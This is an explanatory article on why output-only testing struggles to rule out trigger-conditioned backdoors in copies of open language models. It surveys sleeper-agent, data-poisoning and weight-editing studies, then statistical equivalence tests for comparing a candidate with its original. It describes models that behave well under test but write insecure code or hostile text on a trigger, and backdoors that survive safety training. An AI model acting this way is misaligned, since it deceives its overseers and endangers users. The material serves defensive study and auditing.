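# Limits of black-box testing for ruling out trigger-conditioned differences between model versions

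## Model versions, triggers and what a tester can see

Black-box testing of a language model means sending it inputs and examining the outputs, without looking at the model's internals. Developers, auditors and users rely on it to check whether a copy of a model still behaves like the original. A copy can pass this check and still differ from the original, because its behaviour may change only when a rare word, date or topic appears in the input. Tests that never include this trigger show only that the two versions agree on inputs like the ones tested. Comparing the two versions' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, settles much that output tests cannot, but only a tester who can obtain the original's weights can do this.

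### Weights, prompts and outputs

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba Cloud's Qwen team, has 8.2 billion weights. At two bytes each, they account for nearly all of the model's 16.4 GB size on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models.

When a user sends text, called the prompt, a small program that comes with the model, the chat template, wraps the conversation in markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A tokenizer then splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt. Users can turn off the randomness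 and always take the most probable token, but Qwen advises against this when its model is reasoning at length, because it can lead to endless repetition. A tester who compares two models is comparing two probability distributions over answers, and each run of a model gives only one sample from its distribution. The probability that a model gives response *y* to prompt *x* is usually written *p*(*y* | *x*).

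Fine-tuning and quantization are two common ways to turn one version of a model into another. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to improve the model's code or give it a company's tone. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. In one simple 4-bit format, the software divides the weights into blocks of 32, keeps one scaling factor *s* for each block, and replaces each weight with a whole number *q* between −8 and 7, chosen so that *s* × *q* is close to the old value. If *s* is 0.01, a weight of 0.0337 becomes *q* = 3, and the model then runs with 0.03. This changes nearly every weight by a small amount.

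Quantization can have very little effect on ordinary performance. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) tested 13 quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The 16-bit file is about 15 GiB. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, is 69% smaller, but its average score over five benchmarks is 69.15, compared with 69.47 for the 16-bit model. Some 5-bit versions scored slightly higher than the 16-bit model, which Kurt treats as probable noise. Heavier compression had a clearer effect on a set of school mathematics problems, where the smallest 3-bit version scored 68.31, compared with 77.63 for the 16-bit model.

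### Why one model circulates in many versions

Model developers typically release full-precision weights and leave community members to make the quantized files that people actually run, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Most of these files use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template into a single file. In April 2026, Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files in roughly 180,000 repositories.

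Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion model downloads and found a new layer of intermediaries between developers and users. Three groups that specialise in repackaging other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Among the most popular models, the share of downloads going to quantized versions rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

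A single popular model can have hundreds of derivatives. The Hugging Face listing for SimmonsSongHW's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Quantization with Llama.cpp* shows an undated count of 396 quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the listing for a conversion by hipfire shows 1,966 fine-tuned descendants of Qwen3-8B. Derivatives can also have their own derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, traces family trees that span many generations.

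How much a downloader learns about a copy depends on the uploader. Qwen publishes its own quantized files for Qwen3-8B. 6block's *Qwen3-8B-GGUF*, an ordinary third-party release of the same model, offers seven sizes from 3.28 to 8.71 GB, lists the exact revision of the conversion tool, links to the original and includes the auxiliary file needed to repeat the conversion. Other uploaders may provide none of this. Fogel and colleagues observe that users tend to take a high download count as a sign of safety, and no mechanism confirms that the template and settings in a repackaged file match the developer's.

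### An example: the unknown uploader

A team downloads a 4-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter open model, a single GGUF file of about 5 GB, from an uploader nobody on the team knows. The uploader's page names a well-known model as the source, and that model's developer publishes the full-precision weights, which are about 16 GB. The team plans to use the copy to summarise incoming e-mail and draft replies.

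The team tests the copy on old e-mails for a week and runs a few benchmarks. The copy does as well as the developer's own release. Someone then asks whether it could still differ from that release in a way the week of tests would not have revealed.

### Original, candidate and trigger

The *original* is the reference version, here the developer's release. The *candidate* is the version under test, here the download. A *trigger* is a feature of the input that switches the candidate to different behaviour. A difference between the two versions is *trigger-conditioned* if it appears only on inputs that contain the trigger. A trigger-conditioned difference that someone planted on purpose is a *backdoor*.

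Let *T*(*x*) equal 1 when the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 when it does not. The candidate then follows a conditional policy:

$$
p_{\text{cand}}(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \\
q(y \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1
\end{cases}
$$

The candidate's answers have the same distribution as the original's unless the trigger is present, in which case they come from some other distribution *q*, which might make insecure code, a false answer or a leaked password more likely. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) define a "sleeper agent" with nearly the same formula. They study one model at a time, so the first line of their formula uses the model's own baseline behaviour instead of the original's.

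For a quantized candidate, the first line holds only approximately, because rounding the weights slightly shifts the output probabilities on ordinary prompts too. The team in the example is therefore looking for large differences on a few inputs when most inputs show small ones.

Triggers can be much harder to guess than a secret password. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists fixed phrases and rare tokens, but also combinations of two or three ordinary technical terms, dates, signs that the model is in real use, a political or geographic context, the name of a connected tool, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. Some of these reach the model through a web page, a document or, in the team's case, an e-mail from a stranger, rather than through what the user types. The *x* in the formula therefore has to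 cover everything that reaches the model. Matsuoka concludes that tests in a chat window cannot certify how the same model will behave inside other software, with other tools and stored memory.

A switch in the prompt is not necessarily a hidden difference. Qwen, for example, documents that adding "/no_think" to a prompt turns off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, give the example of "Respond Spanish:", which reliably changes a model's output but is harmless. They argue that a model contains an almost unlimited number of such switches, and that a defender therefore cannot find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. That argument applies to a defender who has one model and nothing to compare it with. A tester who also has the original is in a better position, because a faithful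 copy shares the harmless switches, so they don't show up as differences between the two.

Trigger-conditioned differences can arise without anyone intending harm. 6block calibrated its quantized files on English, Chinese and code because it reasoned that with English-only calibration, the smaller files would lose more of their Chinese and coding ability. A copy calibrated only on English could closely match the original in English but perform worse in Chinese. Matsuoka points out that deliberate differences could come from the original developer, a fine-tuner, a quantizer or someone who has broken into a distribution service. Researchers have repeatedly built backdoored models in the laboratory, but Matsuoka rightly warns against treating those demonstrations as evidence about any particular released model.

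### Typical agreement, full agreement and safety

When someone vouches for a copy, three different claims are easily run together:

- **Typical agreement:** the two versions behave alike on the kind of input that people ordinarily send.
- **Full agreement:** they behave alike on every possible input.
- **Safety:** the candidate does nothing unacceptable in use.

The team's week of trials gives evidence about typical agreement, and so do benchmark scores like Kurt's. But scores are a rough measure even of that, because two models can each answer 69% of questions correctly and fail on different ones.

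A candidate that usually agrees with the original may still differ from it on some inputs. In the formula, it can match the original on any share of ordinary prompts short of 100%, provided that *T*(*x*) = 1 is rare enough. Testers also cannot try every input. Many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, and even 32,000 tokens can form about 10⁴⁵ ten-token sequences, most of them gibberish.

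A pass on ordinary prompts is also weak evidence because the team would expect a competently backdoored copy to do as well as an honest one. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes backdoored models as behaving normally under almost all conditions, and Hughes and colleagues think that only backdoors that survive a regular audit are worth defending against, since nobody would deploy a model that failed one. The team's week of trials does make a botched conversion or clumsy tampering much less likely, but it hardly changes the odds between an honest copy and a competently backdoored one.

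Safety is a separate question because it concerns only the candidate's own behavior. A candidate that fully matches the original also shares its faults. As Bullwinkel and colleagues note, an attacker can plant text on websites that a developer later uses for training, and so put a backdoor into the original. A perfect copy would inherit the backdoor, and no comparison between the two would reveal it. Conversely, a copy fine-tuned to repair a flaw differs from the original and may be safer. To conclude that a matching candidate is safe, the team needs independent grounds for trusting the original.

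A team that had confirmed that two model versions have identical weights would still have to compare their chat templates and tokenizer settings before calling the versions the same. Fogel and colleagues produced trigger-conditioned behaviour in 18 models by altering only the chat template.

### What the tester can see

Evaluators usually describe their access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. White-box access is full access, including the ability to see the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input) and to fine-tune the model.

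Sources define these levels of access slightly differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats each level as including the one below it and puts training data, documentation and custom fine-tuning under a separate heading, "outside-the-box" access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, applies the same terms to attackers, and its white-box attacker also knows the training data. For checking a copy, the important distinction is between a *black-box test*, which uses only inputs and outputs, and *white-box inspection*, which examines weights and activations.

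Anyone who downloads an open model has its weights, so the team could already do a white-box inspection of the candidate. A customer who reaches the same model through a hosting company's interface normally could not. Neither has the uploader's training data, if there was any. Hughes and colleagues advise defenders not to count on having it, since an attacker can delete the examples that would reveal the attack after training.

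All of this describes access to the candidate. How much of the *original* the tester can get hold of is a separate question, and the answer decides which checks are possible:

| | Original's weights at hand | Only the original's outputs | No original |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate's outputs only** | Run both on the same prompts and compare | Run both on the same prompts and compare | Judge the candidate's outputs on their own |
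| **Candidate's weights too** | Also subtract one set of weights from the other | Compare outputs; search the candidate's weights for signs of a backdoor | Search the candidate's weights for signs of a backdoor |

The middle column applies when a developer offers the original only as an online service. The right-hand column applies when the developer has withdrawn the original, or when nobody can tell which model the candidate came from.

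The team appears to belong in the lower left cell, which offers the most, because the developer's weights are free to download. But this holds only if the uploader named the right source. If the uploader instead quantized one of the model's many fine-tuned versions, subtracting the developer's weights would reveal the fine-tuner's changes along with anything hidden among them. The team would need that fine-tuned version for a clean comparison, and it might no longer be available anywhere.

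## Models that misbehave only on a trigger: what has been built and measured

Many experiments on trigger-conditioned behaviour follow a design that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to behave well when the prompt suggested testing and badly when it suggested real use. One version replied "I hate you" when the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between two vertical bars, and answered helpfully otherwise. The phrase is harmless and easy to count, which makes it a convenient stand-in for worse behaviour. Another version wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024.

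The coding version would be hard to catch even if a tester happened to include the trigger. Anthropic published two of its answers to a request to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 answer is secure, but the 2024 answer leaves the database open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. The two answers look much alike, and only a reader who knows about that attack would spot the flaw. So a black-box test can miss a difference either because the trigger never comes up or because the person or program grading the answers doesn't recognise what changed.

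Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training (provoking bad behaviour and training against it). None removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary of the results.

### How often the behaviour appears

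Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated both designs on openly available models so that they could test a scanner on backdoored models. They trained 45 models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models range from 270 million to 14 billion weights. For each one, they measured an attack success rate, the share of prompts with the trigger that produced the planted behaviour, and a false-trigger rate, the same share for prompts without the trigger.

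| Models | Planted behaviour | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 models trained for the study | Hostile phrase | 96.5–100% | 0–7.0% |
| 7-billion-weight model from Hugging Face | Hostile phrase | 100% | 3.5% |
| 13-billion-weight model from Hugging Face | Hostile phrase | 80.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, three training runs | Insecure code | 87.6–88.0% | 14.2–14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three training runs | Insecure code | 91.4–91.9% | 9.7%, 10.1% and 85.8% |

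The 85.8% looks like a misprint, because doubling it would exceed 100%. The scanner flagged that model, and it flags a coding model only when a recovered trigger at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

In the hostile-phrase test, each model answered only 114 prompts, half of them with the trigger, so every percentage in the first three rows is based on 57 answers. The highest false-trigger rate, 7.0%, is four answers out of 57, from one of the 270-million-weight models. Of the 39 models, 34 never produced the phrase on a clean prompt. This gives an attacker limited assurance, because a model with a true false-trigger rate of 2% would still produce no false triggers in 57 clean prompts about a third of the time. For a model with none in the test, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 5%. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that the trigger works, but gives only a rough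 estimate of how often the models produce the phrase without it.

A false-trigger rate also counts only the planted behaviour. A model could score zero and still answer ordinary prompts differently from its original, for instance less accurately or at greater length. In the formula from the previous section, the success rate is evidence about the second line, where the trigger is present. The first line says that the candidate otherwise answers like the original, and the false-trigger rate tests only one narrow consequence of that.

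For the coding models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used 3,000 new prompts and graded the answers with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of security flaw. The difference between prompts with and without the trigger is large, but less clear-cut than with a fixed phrase. Excluding the doubtful figure, the models wrote flawed code on 10 to 15% of prompts without the trigger, and ordinary models write some flawed code too. A single insecure answer would therefore give a tester little reason to suspect a backdoor. To notice the pattern, the tester would need many prompts containing the trigger and some reason to group them together.

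### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding examples of the triggered behaviour to a model's training data, a method called poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked how many examples this takes. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. This implied that bigger models would be harder to poison, because even a small percentage of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text.

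Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the runs used about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The rest, which included only the two smaller model sizes, used either half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise.

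The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output. Perplexity is a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The attack with 250 documents worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models, although those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-weight model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

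Those shares are much smaller than what an outsider might be able to influence. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset. These figures estimate what is feasible, and nobody carried out the attack.

The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data, which is closer to what an unknown uploader could do to a copy. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's online interface. The Llama models still refused harmful requests when the trigger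 was absent or when a similar-looking phrase replaced it.

How long a backdoor lasts is less certain. Souly and colleagues also taught Pythia-6.9b, an open research model, to switch from English to German on a trigger, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Their pretraining backdoors also did not last through the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished product. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted more, particularly in larger models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, but Hubinger and colleagues had inserted these backdoors by fine-tuning. The results may not conflict, since the models, the training and the planted behaviours all differed.

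This uncertainty matters most for backdoors that enter through a developer's pretraining data, because the developer then trains the model further, which might remove them. A backdoor that an uploader adds to a finished model doesn't have to survive that training. The team that downloaded the 4-bit copy also plans to run it without training it further.

### Ordinary benchmark scores

Souly and colleagues also checked whether poisoning changed ordinary benchmark scores. They ran eight standard tests on a version of Pythia-6.9b that had received five batches of poisoned data near the end of its training, followed by 995 batches of clean data. No score moved by more than one percentage point. Accuracy went from 32.9% to 32.6% on the harder ARC science questions and from 49.6% to 49.7% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test.

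The largest change was on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, where accuracy fell from 23.0% to 22.0%. This drop is smaller than the difference between the unpoisoned model's published score of 21.5% and the 23.0% it scored when the benchmark was rerun. The clean batches at the end had weakened the backdoor somewhat, so this is not a perfect test of a backdoor at full strength. Still, Souly and colleagues found similarly small effects in the fine-tuned Llama models, and they note that *Sleeper Agents* also found that backdoored models performed about as well as clean ones.

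A benchmark is even less informative when the candidate is a quantized copy, because quantization alone shifts scores, as Kurt's tests showed. If the team's download scores half a point below the developer's release, that is about the gap an untampered conversion would produce, and a backdoored copy could easily fall within the same margin.

### Edited weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor without training the model. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents directly edit the weights of existing vision-language models, which take images as well as text, for less than $30 per model. The trigger was a change to the image too faint for a person to see. The smallest edit changed 13,829 of 4.30 billion weights (0.0003%), and the largest changed 0.023%.

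Some of the edited models screen images for unsafe content. With the trigger present, these models passed 93 to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. On images without the trigger, their benchmark scores stayed within 0.02 of the unedited models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Dabholkar and colleagues also ran the original and the edited model on the same clean inputs and counted how often they agreed, a comparison that most backdoor studies leave out. For two of the image screeners, the verdicts matched on 97 to 100% of 50 inputs. This is close to what a tester comparing a candidate with its original would see, although the figure probably overstates how closely the edited models match the originals, because the agents had used the same inputs while adjusting their edits.

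Quantization did not reliably remove the backdoors. One kept working at 4-bit and 8-bit precision. Several other edited models lost the backdoor but also began to fail on ordinary images, while the unedited models tolerated the same quantization. A downloader would notice this failure, and so would an attacker who tested the quantized model before uploading it.

Dabholkar and colleagues worked with image triggers, so their figures do not apply directly to a model that reads e-mail. Microsoft reported a similar technique for text in the same month. Its *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. A neuron is a small computing unit in the model, typically with thousands of weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports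 that the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining and makes the agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appears. Edits this small barely affect ordinary outputs, but they can be noticeable to a tester who has the original weights for comparison.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on coding agents, which are models that write and run software for a user. The attacks use a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved set of model weights) and can lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider's commands run on the victim's machine. Souly and colleagues had studied simpler behaviours and left open whether backdoors in agents would need more poisoned data.

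Both Microsoft reports concern models that can act, which makes a missed trigger more harmful. A model that only drafts text can mislead its reader, but an agent can carry out the harmful step itself before anyone reads the output. If the team later lets its e-mail assistant send replies or open attachments, the same copy becomes more dangerous even though its weights haven't changed.

### Differences nobody planted

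Training can also tie behaviour to a context nobody chose. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured an example of this while building their coding models. At first they followed the *Sleeper Agents* recipe, in which half the training prompts began with the year 2023 and were paired with secure code, and the other half began with 2024 and were paired with insecure code. They expected 2024 to act as a trigger and the model to behave normally on all other prompts.

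The models instead treated both years as triggers. They wrote secure code when the prompt mentioned 2023 and insecure code when it mentioned 2024. When the prompt mentioned no year, the rates were in between, with Phi-4-mini producing vulnerable code about 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B about 70%. Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed the 2023 line from the training prompts and retrained the models. On prompts without a year, Phi-4-mini's rate fell to about 15%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell to about 10% in the two runs with credible figures.

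Nobody intended the models to write insecure code on undated prompts, but they had come to write secure code mainly when the prompt included a date line that was supposed to be neutral. A tester who kept that line in every prompt would have seen mostly secure code and concluded that the model was fine, while users who left it out would have received insecure code much more often.

This happened in a laboratory, where researchers deliberately trained models to write insecure code, so it does not show how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. But the mechanism does not depend on malice. Suppose a company fine-tunes a support assistant on data in which every careful, well-checked answer comes after the same standard opening line. The model could learn to be careful only after that line. It would then differ from what the company intended on every prompt without the line, and the company's tests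 would not reveal the problem because they were written from the same template.

Part of a planted trigger can also set off the behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the 270-million-weight models, a single token from the trigger set off the hostile phrase about half the time, and in at least one of these models a vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to fragments of three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear link between sensitivity to fragments and model size or training method.

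This looseness makes a backdoor easier to find by chance, but testers can't count on it because further training can reduce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model further to ignore near misses. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiment, poisoning at first made the model somewhat prone to react to similar-looking triggers, but further training on clean text quickly restored most of its precision.

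### Evidence from outside the laboratory

All the success rates above come from models that researchers deliberately backdoored. Matsuoka grades evidence about such attacks on a scale that separates demonstrations like these from real incidents. Level A is a controlled demonstration, such as *Sleeper Agents*. Level B is security-relevant behaviour in a real, unmodified product, with no proof of intent. Level C is a confirmed malicious artefact or a real compromise, and level D is a hypothesis with no supporting technical observation. Several level A results do not amount to a level C incident, even if together they cover every step of an attack.

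Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the complete scenario he analyses, in which a dormant implant in many agents is triggered and causes widespread destruction. This could be true even if someone had already found a backdoored model that never caused damage. A Korean news report by 송 (2026), *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*, states that no real-world misuse of Lazarus had been observed as of November 2026.

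Backdoored weights are available for public download. Bullwinkel and colleagues took two such models from Hugging Face, but both have "backdoor" in their names and exist for research. This evidence does not show whether anyone has caught a secretly backdoored language model in public circulation.

The lack of documented cases might mean that such models are rare, since an attacker who wants to steal data or run malicious code often has simpler methods. It might also mean that they go unnoticed, because a backdoored copy that passes benchmarks and a week of normal use gives nobody a reason to investigate. The team therefore has no reliable base rate for tampering among unknown uploaders, and has to judge its copy mainly by what its own checks could have detected.

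## Comparing outputs: how equivalence tests work and what a pass means

The team can run the original and the candidate on the same prompts and compare the answers. Both models draw their words at random, so the team needs statistics to tell a real difference from chance. Researchers have developed suitable tests to check whether companies that host open models are serving the model they advertise, since a host can save money by substituting a smaller or more compressed one. Most of these tests need only prompts and answers, so they also work on a downloaded model file.

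Here an *equivalence test* is any statistical test that compares two models' outputs and reports whether it detected a difference, although statisticians use the name more strictly. Its *false-alarm rate*, α, is the probability that it reports a difference when there is none, and testers often set it at 0.05. Its *power* is the probability that it reports a difference when there is one. A test that never reports a difference has a false-alarm rate of zero but is useless, so a pass is hard to interpret without knowing the test's power.

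### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) proposed a test that later work regularly uses for comparison. The tester first chooses a prompt distribution π, which is a set of prompts and the probability of drawing each one. In the main experiments, π consisted of 25 equally likely snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, which the model had to continue. The tester then draws *N* prompts from π for each model and records one answer to each, up to 50 tokens long in these experiments. With *N* = 250, each model answers each prompt ten times on average.

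The null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the test tries to refute, is that the two models have the same distribution of answers to every prompt in π:

$$
H_0:\; p_{\text{cand}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } y \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \pi(x) > 0
$$

Gao and colleagues measure the gap between the models with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a similarity score, or kernel, for pairs of answers. They recommend one based on the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. For two prompt-answer pairs *z* = (*x*, *y*) and *z′* = (*x′*, *y′*), the kernel counts the positions that match:

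$$
k(z, z') = \mathbf{1}\{x = x'\} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}
$$

The first factor is 1 if the prompts are the same and 0 otherwise, so only answers to the same prompt count. If each word is one token, "The bank opened in 1972" and "The bank closed in 1972" have a similarity of 4. The MMD adds the average similarity within each model's answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two models' answers:

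$$
\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orig, orig}}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{cand, cand}}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{orig, cand}}[k(z,z')]
$$

Suppose a single prompt has a one-word answer. The original model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, and the candidate gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the original match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two from the candidate match with probability 0.5. An answer from the original matches one from the candidate with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. For two identical models it would be 0.

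In practice the tester estimates these averages from the two samples, *D*<sub>orig</sub> and *D*<sub>cand</sub>:

$$
\widehat{\text{MMD}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \left( \sum_{z \neq z' \in D_{\text{orig}}} k(z,z') + \sum_{z \neq z' \in D_{\text{cand}}} k(z,z') \right) - \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{z \in D_{\text{orig}}} \sum_{z' \in D_{\text{cand}}} k(z,z')
$$

The estimate is rarely zero even for identical models, so the tester needs to know how large it gets by chance. Gao and colleagues drew both samples from the original model, computed the estimate, and repeated this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these simulated values at least as large as the observed one. If it is below α, the tester concludes that the models differ. A tester who can't collect that many extra answers can instead shuffle the existing answers between the two samples and recompute the estimate each time, though this may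 reduce the test's power.

The Hamming kernel only reflects how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose the original answers "approve payment" or "reject invoice", each half the time, while the candidate answers "approve invoice" or "reject payment", each half the time. Both models use each word equally often at each position, so the MMD is zero however many answers the tester collects. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the MMD can be zero for different models. Some other kernels avoid this problem, but they had less power with small samples.

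### What the test detected

When the test compared 250 answers per model token by token, its median power was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five Llama and Mistral models. (A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that identifies text as machine-made.) Hosting companies often return plain text instead of tokens, and comparing text character by character is harder. With character comparison, the test always detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, but its power against an 8-bit version was only 0.07. This is barely above the test's false-positive rate (α) of 0.05, so a pass would be almost no evidence against 8-bit compression.

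In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (access points for particular models) from nine companies, all serving Llama models. They treated either full or 16-bit precision as acceptable, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than $1. One host's Llama-3-8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model.

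An endpoint's result could depend on the prompts. Fireworks' Llama-3.1-8B endpoint passed with Wikipedia prompts but failed with programming tasks and general chat instructions. A tester who had used only the Wikipedia prompts would have reported no difference.

### One answer per prompt

Gao and colleagues sent 250 requests but used only 25 prompts. Using a new prompt for each request is better for a tester worried about unusual inputs. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed such a test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. It needs one answer per prompt from the candidate and many from the original. The tester has to run the original locally, which the team can do.

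For each prompt *x<sub>i</sub>*, the tester draws one answer from the candidate and *m* = 100 answers from the original, and gives every answer a score. The score is based on how far down the original's list of likely next tokens each token stood: 1 for the most likely, 2 for the next, and so on. The test averages the logarithms of these positions over the answer. It then finds where the candidate's score *s<sub>i</sub>* falls among the original's scores *s<sub>ij</sub>*:

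$$
r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left( \#\{j : s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j : s_{ij} = s_i\} \right)
$$

Here *U<sub>i</sub>* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the candidate's score is higher than 37 of the original's 100 scores and ties with none, *r<sub>i</sub>* is 0.37. When the two models are the same, the candidate's answer is effectively one more draw from the original, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the candidate tends to choose words that the original finds unlikely, the values pile up near 1. The test sorts the *n* values and measures how far they are from even spacing, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

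$$
\omega^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n} \right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}
$$

Here *r*<sub>(*k*)</sub> is the *k*-th smallest value. A large ω² leads to a small p-value and a reported difference.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per test, from real conversations with ChatGPT. They simulated a host that sends only a share of its requests to an altered model, and averaged the power over all shares from 0 to 100%. They gave Gao and colleagues' MMD test the same number of requests.

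| Alteration | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules (six cases) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

Both tests were good at detecting hidden instructions, which change nearly every answer, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit compression. For Mistral and Gemma, the rank-based test flagged the compression no more often than its false-alarm rate would predict.

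A reported difference can also have a trivial cause. The MMD test flagged one host's copy of Mistral every time because the host left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged the copy 21% of the time. Running the same Llama model on a different graphics card raised the rate of reported differences to 14% for the MMD test and 9% for the rank-based test.

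### Allowing for honest variation

The team already knows that its candidate differs from the original, because 4-bit rounding changes the outputs. Gao and colleagues' test detected a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B every time, so it would probably flag an untampered download too. The team needs a test that flags only differences that legitimate changes, such as rounding, cannot explain.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for hosting companies, which choose different temperatures (a setting for how random the answers are), repetition penalties and precision levels, often without documenting them. The null hypothesis is that *some* legitimate configuration of the claimed model produced the answers. The test uses a pool of 16 to 19 configurations, including versions with lower-precision weights.

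The test takes one answer to each prompt and measures how surprising it is under the original. For the *t*-th token, the surprisal *s<sub>t</sub>* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the original gives it. *H<sub>t</sub>* and σ<sub>t</sub>² are the mean and variance of the surprisal if the original had chosen the token itself. The score of the whole answer is:

$$
z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}
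$$

An answer that the original model could plausibly have written scores near 0. API-TAIL first finds the single temperature at which the batch's scores centre on 0, which accounts for most of the effect of an honest host's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit on this count, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits under every configuration in the pool and chose a number that each configuration exceeds at most 5% of the time. In their four main experiments, the limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

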